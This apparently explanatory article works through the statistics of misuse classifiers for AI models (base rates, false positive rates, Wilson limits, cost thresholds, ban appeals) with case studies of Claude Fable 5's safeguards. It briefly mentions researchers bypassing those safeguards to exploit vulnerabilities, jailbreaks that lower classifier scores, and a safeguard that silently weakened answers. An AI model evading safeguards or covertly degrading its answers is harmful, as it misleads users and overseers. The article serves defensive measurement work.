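This works well for common events. With a flag rate of 5%, a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the base rate is 4 / 89, or about 4.5%. If the FPR were really 1.1%, the estimate would fall only to 4.4%.

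Now suppose that 1 message in 100,000 is misuse and that the detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%. In a million messages, it will flag nine of the ten cases of misuse and about 500 harmless messages, which is a flag rate of 0.0509%. The provider knows the flag rate exactly but has to estimate the FPR from a test.

| FPR found in the test | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.049% | 0.0021% (1 in 47,000) |
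| 0.050% | 0.0010% (1 in 100,000) |
| 0.051% | below zero |

An error of 0.001 percentage points in the FPR can double the estimate or give an impossible value. That error is only 2% of the FPR, but it is as large as the base rate. The formula subtracts one number from another that is almost equal, and any error in the FPR carries over almost in full to the result. To reduce the typical error in the FPR to 0.001 percentage points, the provider would need about 5 million labelled benign messages that very closely resemble live traffic.

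Labelling some of the flags is much cheaper. It gives the detector's precision on live traffic, and the earlier formula that links precision to the flag rate can then be turned round:

base rate = precision × flag rate / recall

In the example, about 1.8% of flags are correct, so a random sample of 1,000 flags would contain about 18 cases of misuse. The estimated rate of misuse is then 0.018 × 0.0509% / 0.9, or again about 1 in 100,000, with a typical sampling error of about a quarter of the estimate. This method doesn't require the FPR.

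Even without labels, the same equation gives a maximum for the base rate, since precision cannot exceed 1. Anthropic's two-stage system flags 0.05% of traffic, so if it catches at least half of the misuse it looks for, that misuse makes up at most 0.1% of traffic.

### Misuse that nobody detects

Recall is the hardest of these quantities to check, because developers measure it on misuse they already know about, such as attacks written by their own testers or cases they caught earlier. If the detector in the example really catches 30% of misuse rather than 90%, the base rate is 3 in 100,000, three times the provider's estimate. Labelling the flags more carefully would not reveal the error.

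Random sampling can find misuse that the detector misses, but the people labelling the sample can miss misuse too. An attacker may split a task into harmless-looking questions, perhaps across several accounts, so that a careful reader wouldn't call any single conversation misuse. Prevalence estimates are therefore best treated as minimums, as long as the provider has removed the false positives.

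Undetected misuse has no such effect on precision. If a new kind of misuse appears that the detector never flags, the base rate rises and recall falls by the same factor, but the numbers of correct flags and false alarms stay the same. A provider can therefore know quite well what share of its flags are correct while having little idea how much misuse its traffic contains.

A provider can still get precision wrong by combining a base rate and a recall that refer to different sets of misuse. Suppose the provider in the example learns that the true rate is 3 in 100,000 but keeps using the 90% recall from its test on known attacks. The r-precision formula will then give about 5%, but only 1.8% of the provider's flags are correct.

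## Deciding how many false alarms each response can bear

The number of false alarms a provider can tolerate depends on how it responds to a flag. The provider in the last example flags about 55 harmless messages for each case of misuse. If it banned the sender of every flagged message, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent. If it only sent flagged messages to a weaker model, the harmless ones would get slightly worse answers.

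### Precision against recall

Earlier fingerprinting researchers mostly tried to maximise recall. Wang instead maximised precision and required a recall of only 0.2. Wang thought an attacker who misses most visits but is rarely wrong about the ones they flag threatens privacy more than one who catches nearly every visit but raises many false alarms. Wang gave three arguments for this, and each holds only partly for an AI provider.

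A provider can often act on alarms that are mostly wrong, although an eavesdropper who wants to know whether a particular person read a particular page cannot. When 1 message in 100,000 is misuse and 1.8% of flags are correct, a flagged message is 1,800 times as likely to be misuse as a message picked at random, which is reason enough to run a slower and more accurate check on it.

Wang's second argument is that even a low recall can have a chilling effect, because a whistleblower with a 10% chance of exposure on each visit may decide not to visit at all. Misusers of a chatbot usually have less to lose, because they can open another account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return. But O'Leary told the Canadian government that the person it banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting had used a second account, which the company found only after the person's name became public.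 False alarms also have a chilling effect. A virologist whose questions keep triggering blocks may stop asking them. A hostile eavesdropper would not mind that, but the provider would lose a legitimate user.

The third argument is that people return to the same sites. With a recall of 0.2, an attacker has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten visits, if detections are independent. A provider that wants to find people who write malware every week can rely on repetition in the same way, although someone who has found a wording that escapes the classifier will probably reuse it. Repetition doesn't help when a single answer could do the damage, because a classifier with a recall of 0.2 would miss four out of five such requests.

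Wang acknowledges that recall matters as much as precision in some cases, such as measuring how often people visit a page. An eavesdropper only watches, so Wang had no reason to consider prevention, which is often the main purpose of a misuse classifier.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that an item is misuse, given everything the provider knows about it. Let C_false be the loss from acting on a harmless item, and C_miss the loss from leaving misuse alone. C_miss includes only the harm that the response would have prevented. For example, if the response is to send a dangerous request to a weaker model, C_miss is the harm from the extra help the stronger model would have given.

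Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a case of misuse is as harmful as raising a false alarm, the provider should act when misuse is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the provider should act whenever the probability of misuse is above 1%.

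The rule can also be written in terms of the base ratio. Before the provider looks at an item, the odds that it is misuse are 1 to r. The classifier's score changes those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a score from misuse divided by the probability of the same score from a harmless item. The provider should then act when

likelihood ratio > r × C_false / C_miss

The left side of the rule depends on the classifier, and the right side depends on how rare misuse is and on the costs. The table applies the rule to three cases with invented costs.

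| Response | C_false | C_miss | Act if p is above | r | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, for possible malware | $1 | $10,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |
| Weaker model, for possible bioweapons work | $1 | $1 million | 0.0001% | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Account ban | $500 | $2,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 2,500 |

For possible malware, the provider should switch models when a message's score is at least ten times as common in misuse as in harmless traffic. A fairly ordinary classifier can reach that ratio. The switch would be worth making even though only about one in 10,000 messages right at the threshold would be misuse.

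With a ratio of 0.1 for bioweapons, the provider should let a message reach the stronger model only if its score is at least ten times as typical of harmless traffic as of misuse. The provider should therefore switch models even for many messages that look more like harmless requests than like misuse. For a subject such as virology, this could block almost all messages from the stronger model.

A ban requires far stronger evidence. A wrongly banned user loses access to paid work and past conversations. C_miss is also low, because a real misuser may return within the hour, so a ban prevents little misuse. For bans, r counts accounts rather than messages, so the likelihood ratio must come from evidence about the whole account.

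The probability in the rule is for a single item, whereas precision is an average over all flags. If a provider bans every account with a p above 20%, more than 20% of its bans will be correct, because every banned account is above the threshold. If it instead lowered the threshold until overall precision fell to 20%, it would ban some people on much weaker evidence than the rule allows.

The formula depends on the harm from false alarms and misses, which is hard to estimate. Nobody knows the expected harm of answering one dangerous biology question. If it were $10,000 instead of $1 million, the likelihood ratio needed would rise from 0.1 to 10, and the company would run an ordinary classifier instead of blocking the whole subject. The harm per false alarm also changes with volume, since a user who puts up with one may leave after the tenth. Because false alarms harm users and misses harm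 the public, a company that considers only its own losses may not choose the threshold that is best for everyone.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers ahead of their precision so that it could launch Claude Fable 5 sooner, and planned to improve precision later. It released the model on June 9, 2026.

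Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Fable 5's new classifiers sent two kinds of requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8: those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that this might no longer be enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. Both reasons make it more harmful for a classifier to miss a case of misuse.

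Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company blocks requests it knows are probably harmless and allows only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected the extra false positives to frustrate users.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Disguising a dangerous request may lower its score, but if the margin is wide, the score will still be in the blocked region. The cost rule assumes that the provider knows what scores misuse will get. If attackers can lower their scores, the threshold has to be lower than past misuse would suggest.

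In a later post, Anthropic set out four categories of cybersecurity work and how the classifiers treat each one:

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
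| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The launch post said the safeguards affected "less than 5% of sessions" on average, and early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. This flag rate counts sessions, not requests. At a flag rate of 5%, if one session in 10,000 involved misuse, at most 0.2% of flagged sessions could involve misuse. An average over all users also doesn't show how unevenly fallbacks affect different users. If 2% of sessions were about biology and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could stay below 5% even though biologists could not use the model for biology.

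Independent testers also triggered the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. The gap of about five percentage points shows roughly how much a fallback lowers the pass rate, although the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

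### A hidden safeguard and its reversal

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard, aimed at people building competing frontier models. When it detected such work, it weakened Fable's answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access in this way "appalling", and the policy researcher Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. According to the system card's changelog for June 11, the safeguard now triggers an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

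This safeguard affected a very small share of traffic, but each false alarm was unusually harmful. A user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it, whereas one who sees a notice can rephrase the question, try another model or complain. The policy also affected people whom the classifier never flagged, because they could no longer be sure that a poor answer was an ordinary mistake. One argument for hiding a response is that a visible block shows attackers which wording to avoid, but C_false has to include the loss of trust among all users.

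Complaints about the visible safeguards were milder. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, then brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

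Anthropic had found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Blocking it on Fable 5 would prevent little harm, so the cost rule would not justify many more false alarms. But the bypass had just taken the product off the market for more than two weeks, and the company presumably cared a great deal about avoiding a repeat.

### What the August rewrite changed

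*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the blocking of biology questions had become a running joke, and that some users said their sessions stopped mid-task. On August 7, Anthropic explained that it had launched the model in that state because waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

The company has since rewritten the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. This change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork get through far more often, while dual-use requests still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

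Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish how much misuse either version missed. Suppose the old classifier missed 1% of dangerous requests and the new one misses 2%. Twice as many would get through without changing the 85% figure. Precision would rise more than sixfold, because the classifier would catch almost as much misuse with far fewer flags.

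Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If, for illustration, a false alarm cost $1 and a miss cost $1 million, avoiding a million false alarms would offset letting through one more dangerous request. The rewrite may not have let through any more dangerous requests, because a better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake, while moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic describes both a moved boundary and a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones. Outsiders would need recall figures for both versions to judge how much each change contributed.

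Anthropic also did not publish the number of biology fallbacks before and after, or the share that were mistaken. In a help article, it ranks its classifiers by false positive rate but does not give the rates. As of September 2026, the rates were lowest for biology, copying attempts and frontier model development. In these categories, Anthropic charges users for a request even if the classifier blocks it before the model produces any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage are free. Charging makes it more expensive to probe the classifier, but users also pay when it blocks a harmless request by mistake.

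### Bans and appeals

Appeals are some of the only public evidence about mistaken bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives appeal figures for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives them for the first half of 2026. The figures for late 2025 are secondhand, from No AI Lockout.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
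|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The share of bans that users appealed hardly changed, but by 2026 an appeal was about three times as likely to succeed as in late 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

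As with the 2025 figures, the number of mistaken bans depends on the users who never appealed. For early 2026, it would be 42,000 (0.4% of bans) if none of them were wrongly banned, and about 1.2 million if they were wrongly banned as often as those who appealed. Some of these mistaken bans may not have been for misuse, since Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons.

Even if 1.2 million bans were mistaken, about 89% of bans would be correct, far above the 20% threshold in the invented example. That average does not show whether the least certain bans were justified. To find out, Anthropic could review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed and publish the results by reason for the ban.

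A good appeals process lowers C_false, because a wrongly banned user who quickly gets an account back has lost less. But it helps only users who appeal. If only three or four banned users in a hundred do, a provider cannot set its threshold as though appeals will correct every mistake.

### Reporting someone to the police

OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account, and some wanted to alert the police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary explained that the company has loosened its criteria because a user may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack in a chat. O'Leary wrote the letter after the shooting but said the criteria had been revised "several months" earlier.

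A looser standard for reporting users to the police catches more real threats but also sends officers to more people who are not dangerous. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article on reporting online threats, notes OpenAI's concern that officers may investigate people who have broken no law. It adds that the officers' arrival can startle someone and lead to serious harm. Missing a real threat, however, now carries more legal risk for the company. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities.

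The cost rule can justify an uncomfortable number of mistaken police visits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mistaken visit costs $20,000, an attack costs $50 million, and a referral has a one in ten chance of preventing the attack. C_miss is then $5 million, and a referral is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 0.4%. At that threshold, the police would visit about 250 harmless people for each real attacker.

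Many people would reject that, partly because they distrust the numbers and partly because officers would visit people who had done nothing wrong, and a gain to public safety would not compensate them. The harm would also grow as false alarms accumulated. Officers who had made 250 fruitless visits would take the next referral less seriously and be less likely to prevent an attack. People with violent thoughts, including those looking for help, might also stop talking about them.

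OpenAI can withhold an answer or end a chat on much weaker evidence than it needs for a referral, because a user flagged by mistake loses only that answer or conversation. Under changes OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent, and it will be able to end chats that fixate on violence, according to Rijo.

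Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the precision of its referrals without knowing how many involved a real threat. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for more openness about how AI companies handle such cases rather than more police reporting. Figures on outcomes would also help OpenAI set its threshold, although a referral that wasn't followed by violence may have been either a false alarm or a successful intervention.

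### Verified access

A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request, and no classifier can distinguish the two from the text alone. Anthropic's post on cybersecurity safeguards describes the difference as "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Verified access programmes collect that information separately, by checking users before relaxing the safeguards for them.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Its Cyber Verification Program is open to defenders whose work is blocked on Opus, and its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals models with more permissive biology safeguards.

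Verification divides traffic into groups with different base rates. In an invented example, a provider receives a million security-related requests, 100 of which are misuse. Verified professionals send 800,000 of the requests, and only two of those are misuse. The detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% in both groups.

| Group | Requests | Misuse | r | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
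|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified users | 800,000 | 2 | 400,000 | 1.8 | 800 | 0.2% |
| Everyone else | 200,000 | 98 | about 2,000 | 88.2 | 200 | 31% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

If the provider stops using the detector on verified users, it avoids 800 of its 1,000 false alarms and misses about two more cases of misuse. Precision rises from 8% to 31%, even though the detector itself is unchanged.

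Suppose a false alarm costs a professional $100 in lost work and a miss costs $10,000. Exempting the verified group saves $80,000 and adds $18,000 in expected harm, so it is worthwhile. If a miss costs $1 million, as in the bioweapons example, the expected harm rises to $1.8 million, and the provider should keep some classifier even for verified users. Anthropic's life sciences programme relaxes the biology safeguards without removing them.

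The benefit also depends on keeping misusers out of the exempt group. An exemption gives attackers a reason to pose as professionals or steal their accounts. If 20 of the 100 cases of misuse came from verified users, exempting them would let through 18 cases that the detector would have caught. At $10,000 each, those cases would cause $180,000 of harm, more than twice the value of the false alarms avoided.

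## Measuring a very small false positive rate

The cost rule and the r-precision formula both depend on the detector's FPR, which the provider has to measure. Many tests are too small to distinguish a good detector from a much worse one.

Suppose a provider tests two detectors on 10,000 benign messages. On average, detector A wrongly flags 1 benign message in 100,000, and detector B wrongly flags 1 in 20,000. A has a 90% chance of raising no false alarms in the test, and B has a 61% chance. The provider could easily conclude that both have an FPR of zero. But with a recall of 0.9 and r = 100,000, 47% of A's flags would be correct and only 15% of B's.

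### What a test without false alarms proves

If a detector's true FPR is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n benign items is (1 − p)^n. A common upper limit for p is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a test that produces no false positives on 10,000 benign messages gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the false positive rate. At r = 100,000, that limit guarantees a precision of only about 3%.

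The rule works only when there are no false alarms. For any other number, the provider can use the Wilson interval. If f is the observed share of benign items flagged, its upper limit is

[f + z²/2n + z × √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no false alarms, this comes to about 3.84 / n. The Wilson limit is higher than the rule of three because it is the top of a two-sided interval, which leaves about 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.

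The textbook interval for a false positive rate f measured on n visits, f ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n), has zero width when f is zero, so it shows no uncertainty in the estimate. Wang switched to the Wilson method whenever a classifier raised fewer than ten false positives. With a rule for rejecting doubtful flags, Ha-kFP raised no false positives in 80,000 visits to unmonitored pages. The textbook method would have given a precision of 0.999 at r = 1,000, but Wang reported only "at least 0.86".

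Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested several misuse detectors on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. One, the language model GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged none. Its error bar was also zero, because the researchers estimated it by resampling the same sessions, and resampling sessions without false alarms cannot produce any. They warn that a zero result "does not imply zero risk" and also give the Wilson limit.

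| Test with no false alarms | Benign items | Rule of three | Wilson limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's page visits | 80,000 | 0.004% | 0.005% |
| Coding sessions | 3,217 | 0.09% | 0.12% |

With a recall of 0.9, an FPR of 0.12% would give a precision of 43% at r = 1,000 and less than 1% at r = 100,000. Wang's test was 25 times larger, but it would still be too small for most AI traffic. With a recall of 0.4 and r = 100,000, it would show only that precision is at least about 8%.

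A few false alarms also leave a wide margin. In an example of Wang's, a classifier with a recall of 0.45 raises four false positives in 80,000 visits. Its FPR appears to be 0.005%, for a precision of 0.9 at r = 1,000. The Wilson limit is 0.013%, and allowing for uncertainty in the recall too, precision could be as low as 0.76. (Some intermediate values in the paper don't match the example, but recalculating them gives the same result.)

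*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports a false positive rate of "0.0% ± 0.0%" for LLM Guard, an open-source filter. The benign prompts came from a set of 990 that also contained borderline and harmful ones. Even if all 990 had been benign, the upper Wilson limit on the false positive rate would be 0.39%. The filter also missed every directly harmful prompt in 9 of 11 categories, so it may have had no false positives only because it rarely flags plainly worded prompts.

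### How many benign items a test needs

Combining the rule of three with the formula for the highest tolerable FPR gives the size of the smallest useful test:

n = 3 × r × precision / (recall × (1 − precision))

With a recall of 0.9, a detector would have to get through this many benign items without a false alarm:

| r | For precision 0.1 | For precision 0.5 | For precision 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
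| 1,000 | 370 | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 37,000 | 333,000 | 3 million |
| 10 million | 3.7 million | 33 million | 300 million |

For a precision of 0.5 at r = 100,000, the FPR must be at most 0.0009%. Showing this takes about 333,000 benign items without a false alarm, or about 427,000 with the Wilson limit.

A detector that meets the FPR limit can still easily fail a test that allows no false alarms. If its true FPR is 0.00045%, half the 0.0009% limit, it will raise 1.5 false alarms on average in 333,000 items and has only a 22% chance of raising none. A larger test can allow some false alarms. With 1.9 million items, up to ten would still keep the upper confidence limit on the FPR below 0.0009%, and the same detector would pass about three times in four.

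The provider has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it keeps adding items until the detector passes, a bad detector gets several chances to pass, and the risk of being misled rises above 5%. The provider should also choose the threshold on separate data, because setting it just above the highest benign score in the test guarantees zero false alarms on that test. Wang tried several settings of the rejection rule and reported the best, apparently using the same visits to choose the setting and to test it, so the true limit may be somewhat above 0.005%.

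### Which benign traffic to test on

A detector's FPR varies with the kind of benign traffic. Kramár and colleagues measured this for probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The probe they selected for further study reads activations from the middle of the model, averages its evidence over short stretches of text and uses the highest average as its score. They trained it only on short prompts and a few conversations, and every test set differed from the training data.

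The two sets of hard negatives were the most difficult. Cybersecurity experts chose the short ones, which include questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, requests to check code for weaknesses, and questions from students on security courses. The longer ones are synthetic conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never become malicious. The table also shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

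| Benign test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, all about coding | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Coding prompts padded with whole code repositories | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security hard negatives | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 11.48% | 19.67% |

The probe flagged security hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Flash raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary prompts but about twice as many on security questions, so which one ranks better depends on the test set. A simpler probe in the same study flagged 1% of ordinary prompts but 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives.

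The ordinary set had 33,132 prompts, so its 0.7% false positive rate is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point. The hard-negative sets were much smaller. Their published rates are consistent with 10 false alarms in 149 prompts and 7 in 61 conversations, which give 95% intervals of 4% to 12% and 6% to 22%. These intervals overlap, so the conversations may not have been harder than the single prompts.

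Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI mainly studied the company's Iris Cyber Probe, which reads the activations of Reflection's Beam model at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on 52,387 conversations with AI agents. About half came from deployment data and a third from automated red teaming, in which an AI plays a user seeking harmful help. Two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake, supplied the rest. A language model divided the conversations into about a million chunks and labelled each harmful or harmless by working through a series of policy questions.

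To set the threshold, Alfano and colleagues used a separate validation set of traces, which are records of whole conversations. They allowed the probe to flag at most 5% of the benign ones, and also tried a stricter limit of 1%. On the test set, the 5% threshold caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign traces, close to the target. With the thresholds unchanged, the rates on particular kinds of benign traffic were very different:

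| Benign traffic | Flagged at the 1% threshold | Flagged at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Test traces from automated red teaming | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Security requests from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark | 2.00% | 5.73% |
| Test traces from deployment data | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Test traces from Handshake | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Test traces from Gray Swan | 1.75% | 19.30% |

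The rate on all of Reflection's traffic would probably differ from the 6.93% for deployment data. About 45% of the deployment traces in the test set contain something harmful, so they can't be a random sample, and the benign ones were presumably closer to cybersecurity than most conversations.

The validation set is also too small for setting a much stricter threshold. It has 3,846 benign traces, and the 1% threshold flags 38 of them. A single false positive would be a rate of 0.026%, the lowest rate above zero that can be measured on this set. A provider that needs a false positive rate of 0.0009% would have to place its threshold above every benign score in the set, with no data to show how far above.

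The rule of three and the Wilson interval both assume that items are independent, but a thousand messages from one programmer about one project are likely to be flagged or missed together. Alfano and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related conversations. Their standard error for the 5.44% rate is 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.39 if all 3,454 benign traces were independent, so the traces give about as much precision as 1,900 independent ones. The rate for Gray Swan is consistent with 11 flags in 57 traces, and by the same calculation those 57 traces are equivalent to about 21 independent ones.

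To get one FPR for all benign traffic, the provider can measure the rate on each kind and weight it by that kind's share:

overall FPR = sum of (share of benign traffic × FPR on that kind)

If 1% of benign prompts resembled Google's security hard negatives and the rest resembled its ordinary ones, the selected probe's overall FPR would be 0.76%. If 10% resembled the hard negatives, the FPR would be 1.3%.

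Hard negatives matter even more for a stricter detector. If such a detector flags 0.0001% of ordinary messages and 1% of hard negatives, and hard negatives make up 1 in 1,000 benign messages, its overall FPR is 0.0011%. Hard negatives cause 91% of its false alarms. Testing it only on ordinary messages, even millions of them, would give an FPR of about 0.0001%, one eleventh of the true rate.

### Testing on live traffic

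The provider can avoid guessing the mix by using a shadow deployment, in which the detector runs on live traffic and its verdicts are recorded but not acted on. Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate of its two-stage system in a month-long shadow deployment. The results can differ considerably from those on public data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an earlier classifier that Anthropic had set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It refused only 0.038% of production traffic.

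A shadow deployment also makes a huge sample practical, because only flagged messages can be false alarms and nobody has to read the rest. Suppose a detector flags 160 of 10 million messages, which reviewers can check in a few hours. If they find that 90 are misuse and 70 are harmless, the FPR is 0.0007%, with a Wilson upper limit of 0.00088%, just below the 0.0009% needed.

The provider can also calculate precision directly from the same 160 labels, and it is 56%. The FPR is still worth calculating because the provider can use it to estimate precision for a different r, such as that of a new product with similar benign traffic but less misuse.

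Users cannot tell that a shadow deployment is happening, so they behave as usual. Once the detector starts blocking requests, someone whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it several times and trigger a false alarm each time. The FPR per message could then be higher than the rate measured during the shadow deployment.

### When the labels are wrong

At very low FPRs, mistakes in the labels can outnumber the detector's mistakes. Suppose a test set of a million supposedly benign messages contains 100 harmful ones that the labellers missed, an error rate of 1 in 10,000. A detector with a recall of 0.9 will flag 90 of them. Its measured FPR will be at least 0.009%, ten times the 0.0009% limit, even if it never flags a harmless message.

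Skipping the labelling and treating all live traffic as benign would overstate the false positive rate, even though misuse is so rare. At r = 100,000, a million messages contain about ten cases of misuse, and the detector will catch nine. Counting those nine as false alarms would add 0.0009% to the measured false positive rate, which is the whole allowance.

Missed labels of this kind may have affected Iris's results. At the 5% threshold, Iris flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign traces, but 21.0% of the chunks labelled benign in traces that also contained harmful ones. Alfano and colleagues looked at some of these flagged chunks and found that many appeared to be harmful, but they left the labels and the published rates unchanged. Kramár and colleagues also suspected that labelling errors explained some of their poor results, though they thought all their classifiers had plenty of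 room to improve.

Labelling errors can also make a detector look better than it is. The same language-model workflow labelled the training, validation and test data for Iris. If that workflow consistently labelled one kind of harmless request as harmful, the probe would learn the error, and the test would count the resulting false alarms as correct detections. Mariaccia and colleagues used GPT-4 to help label their prompts and also tested it as a detector, but they kept a separate set for evaluating it.

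Leaving out doubtful items has a similar effect. The Iris workflow gave no label when its answers conflicted, and the test ignored those chunks. This affected 80 of the 16,989 user requests in the deployment part of the test set, or 0.5%. That share hardly matters for a detector with an FPR of several percent, but it is about 500 times the 0.0009% limit. A detector is also most likely to make mistakes on doubtful requests.

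Checking every flagged item a second time takes little work and removes most of these errors. Reviewers should recheck flagged items labelled harmful as well as those labelled benign, because rechecking only the apparent false alarms can lower the measured FPR but not raise it. They should also see some unflagged items, without being told which items were flagged, because knowing that the detector flagged an item may make them more likely to agree with it.

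### A procedure for measuring the rate

A provider could put these steps together as follows:

1. Choose the unit and write down what counts as misuse. Divide benign traffic into a few kinds, with hard negatives kept separate, and estimate each kind's share from a random sample of live traffic.
2. Calculate the number of benign items needed for the lowest acceptable precision. Collect several times as many, to allow for a few false alarms and for related items.
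3. Fix the threshold on other data, run the test, and have reviewers recheck every flag without knowing the detector's verdict.
4. Calculate the observed FPR and its Wilson limit for each kind of traffic, and weight both by the shares.
5. Calculate r-precision at several values of r, using both the observed FPR and the upper limit.

In an invented example, a provider tests a malware detector on two kinds of independent messages:

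| Benign messages | Share of traffic | Tested | False alarms | Observed FPR | Wilson limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% |
| Security-related | 1% | 100,000 | 40 | 0.04% | 0.054% |
| All, weighted by share | 100% | | | 0.0005% | 0.0011% |

The combined limit is cautious, because both rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. With a recall of 0.9, the detector's precision would be:

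| r | At the observed FPR | At the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 64% | 45% |
| 1 million | 15% | 8% |

If the provider needs half its flags to be correct at r = 100,000, the detector probably qualifies, but the test is too small to be sure. About half of the combined limit comes from the ordinary messages, where the estimate is based on a single false alarm. In a new test with 3 million ordinary messages, the lower figure would rise from 45% to 52% if the same rates held.

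## Rejecting doubtful alarms by confidence and distance

When a detector's precision is too low, the provider can add a second rule that discards its least trustworthy flags. Wang calls such a rule a precision optimiser. The classifier first labels each page visit, and the rule then applies only to visits labelled as a monitored page. It can turn these flags into negatives, but it can't add flags or reassign a visit to a different monitored page.

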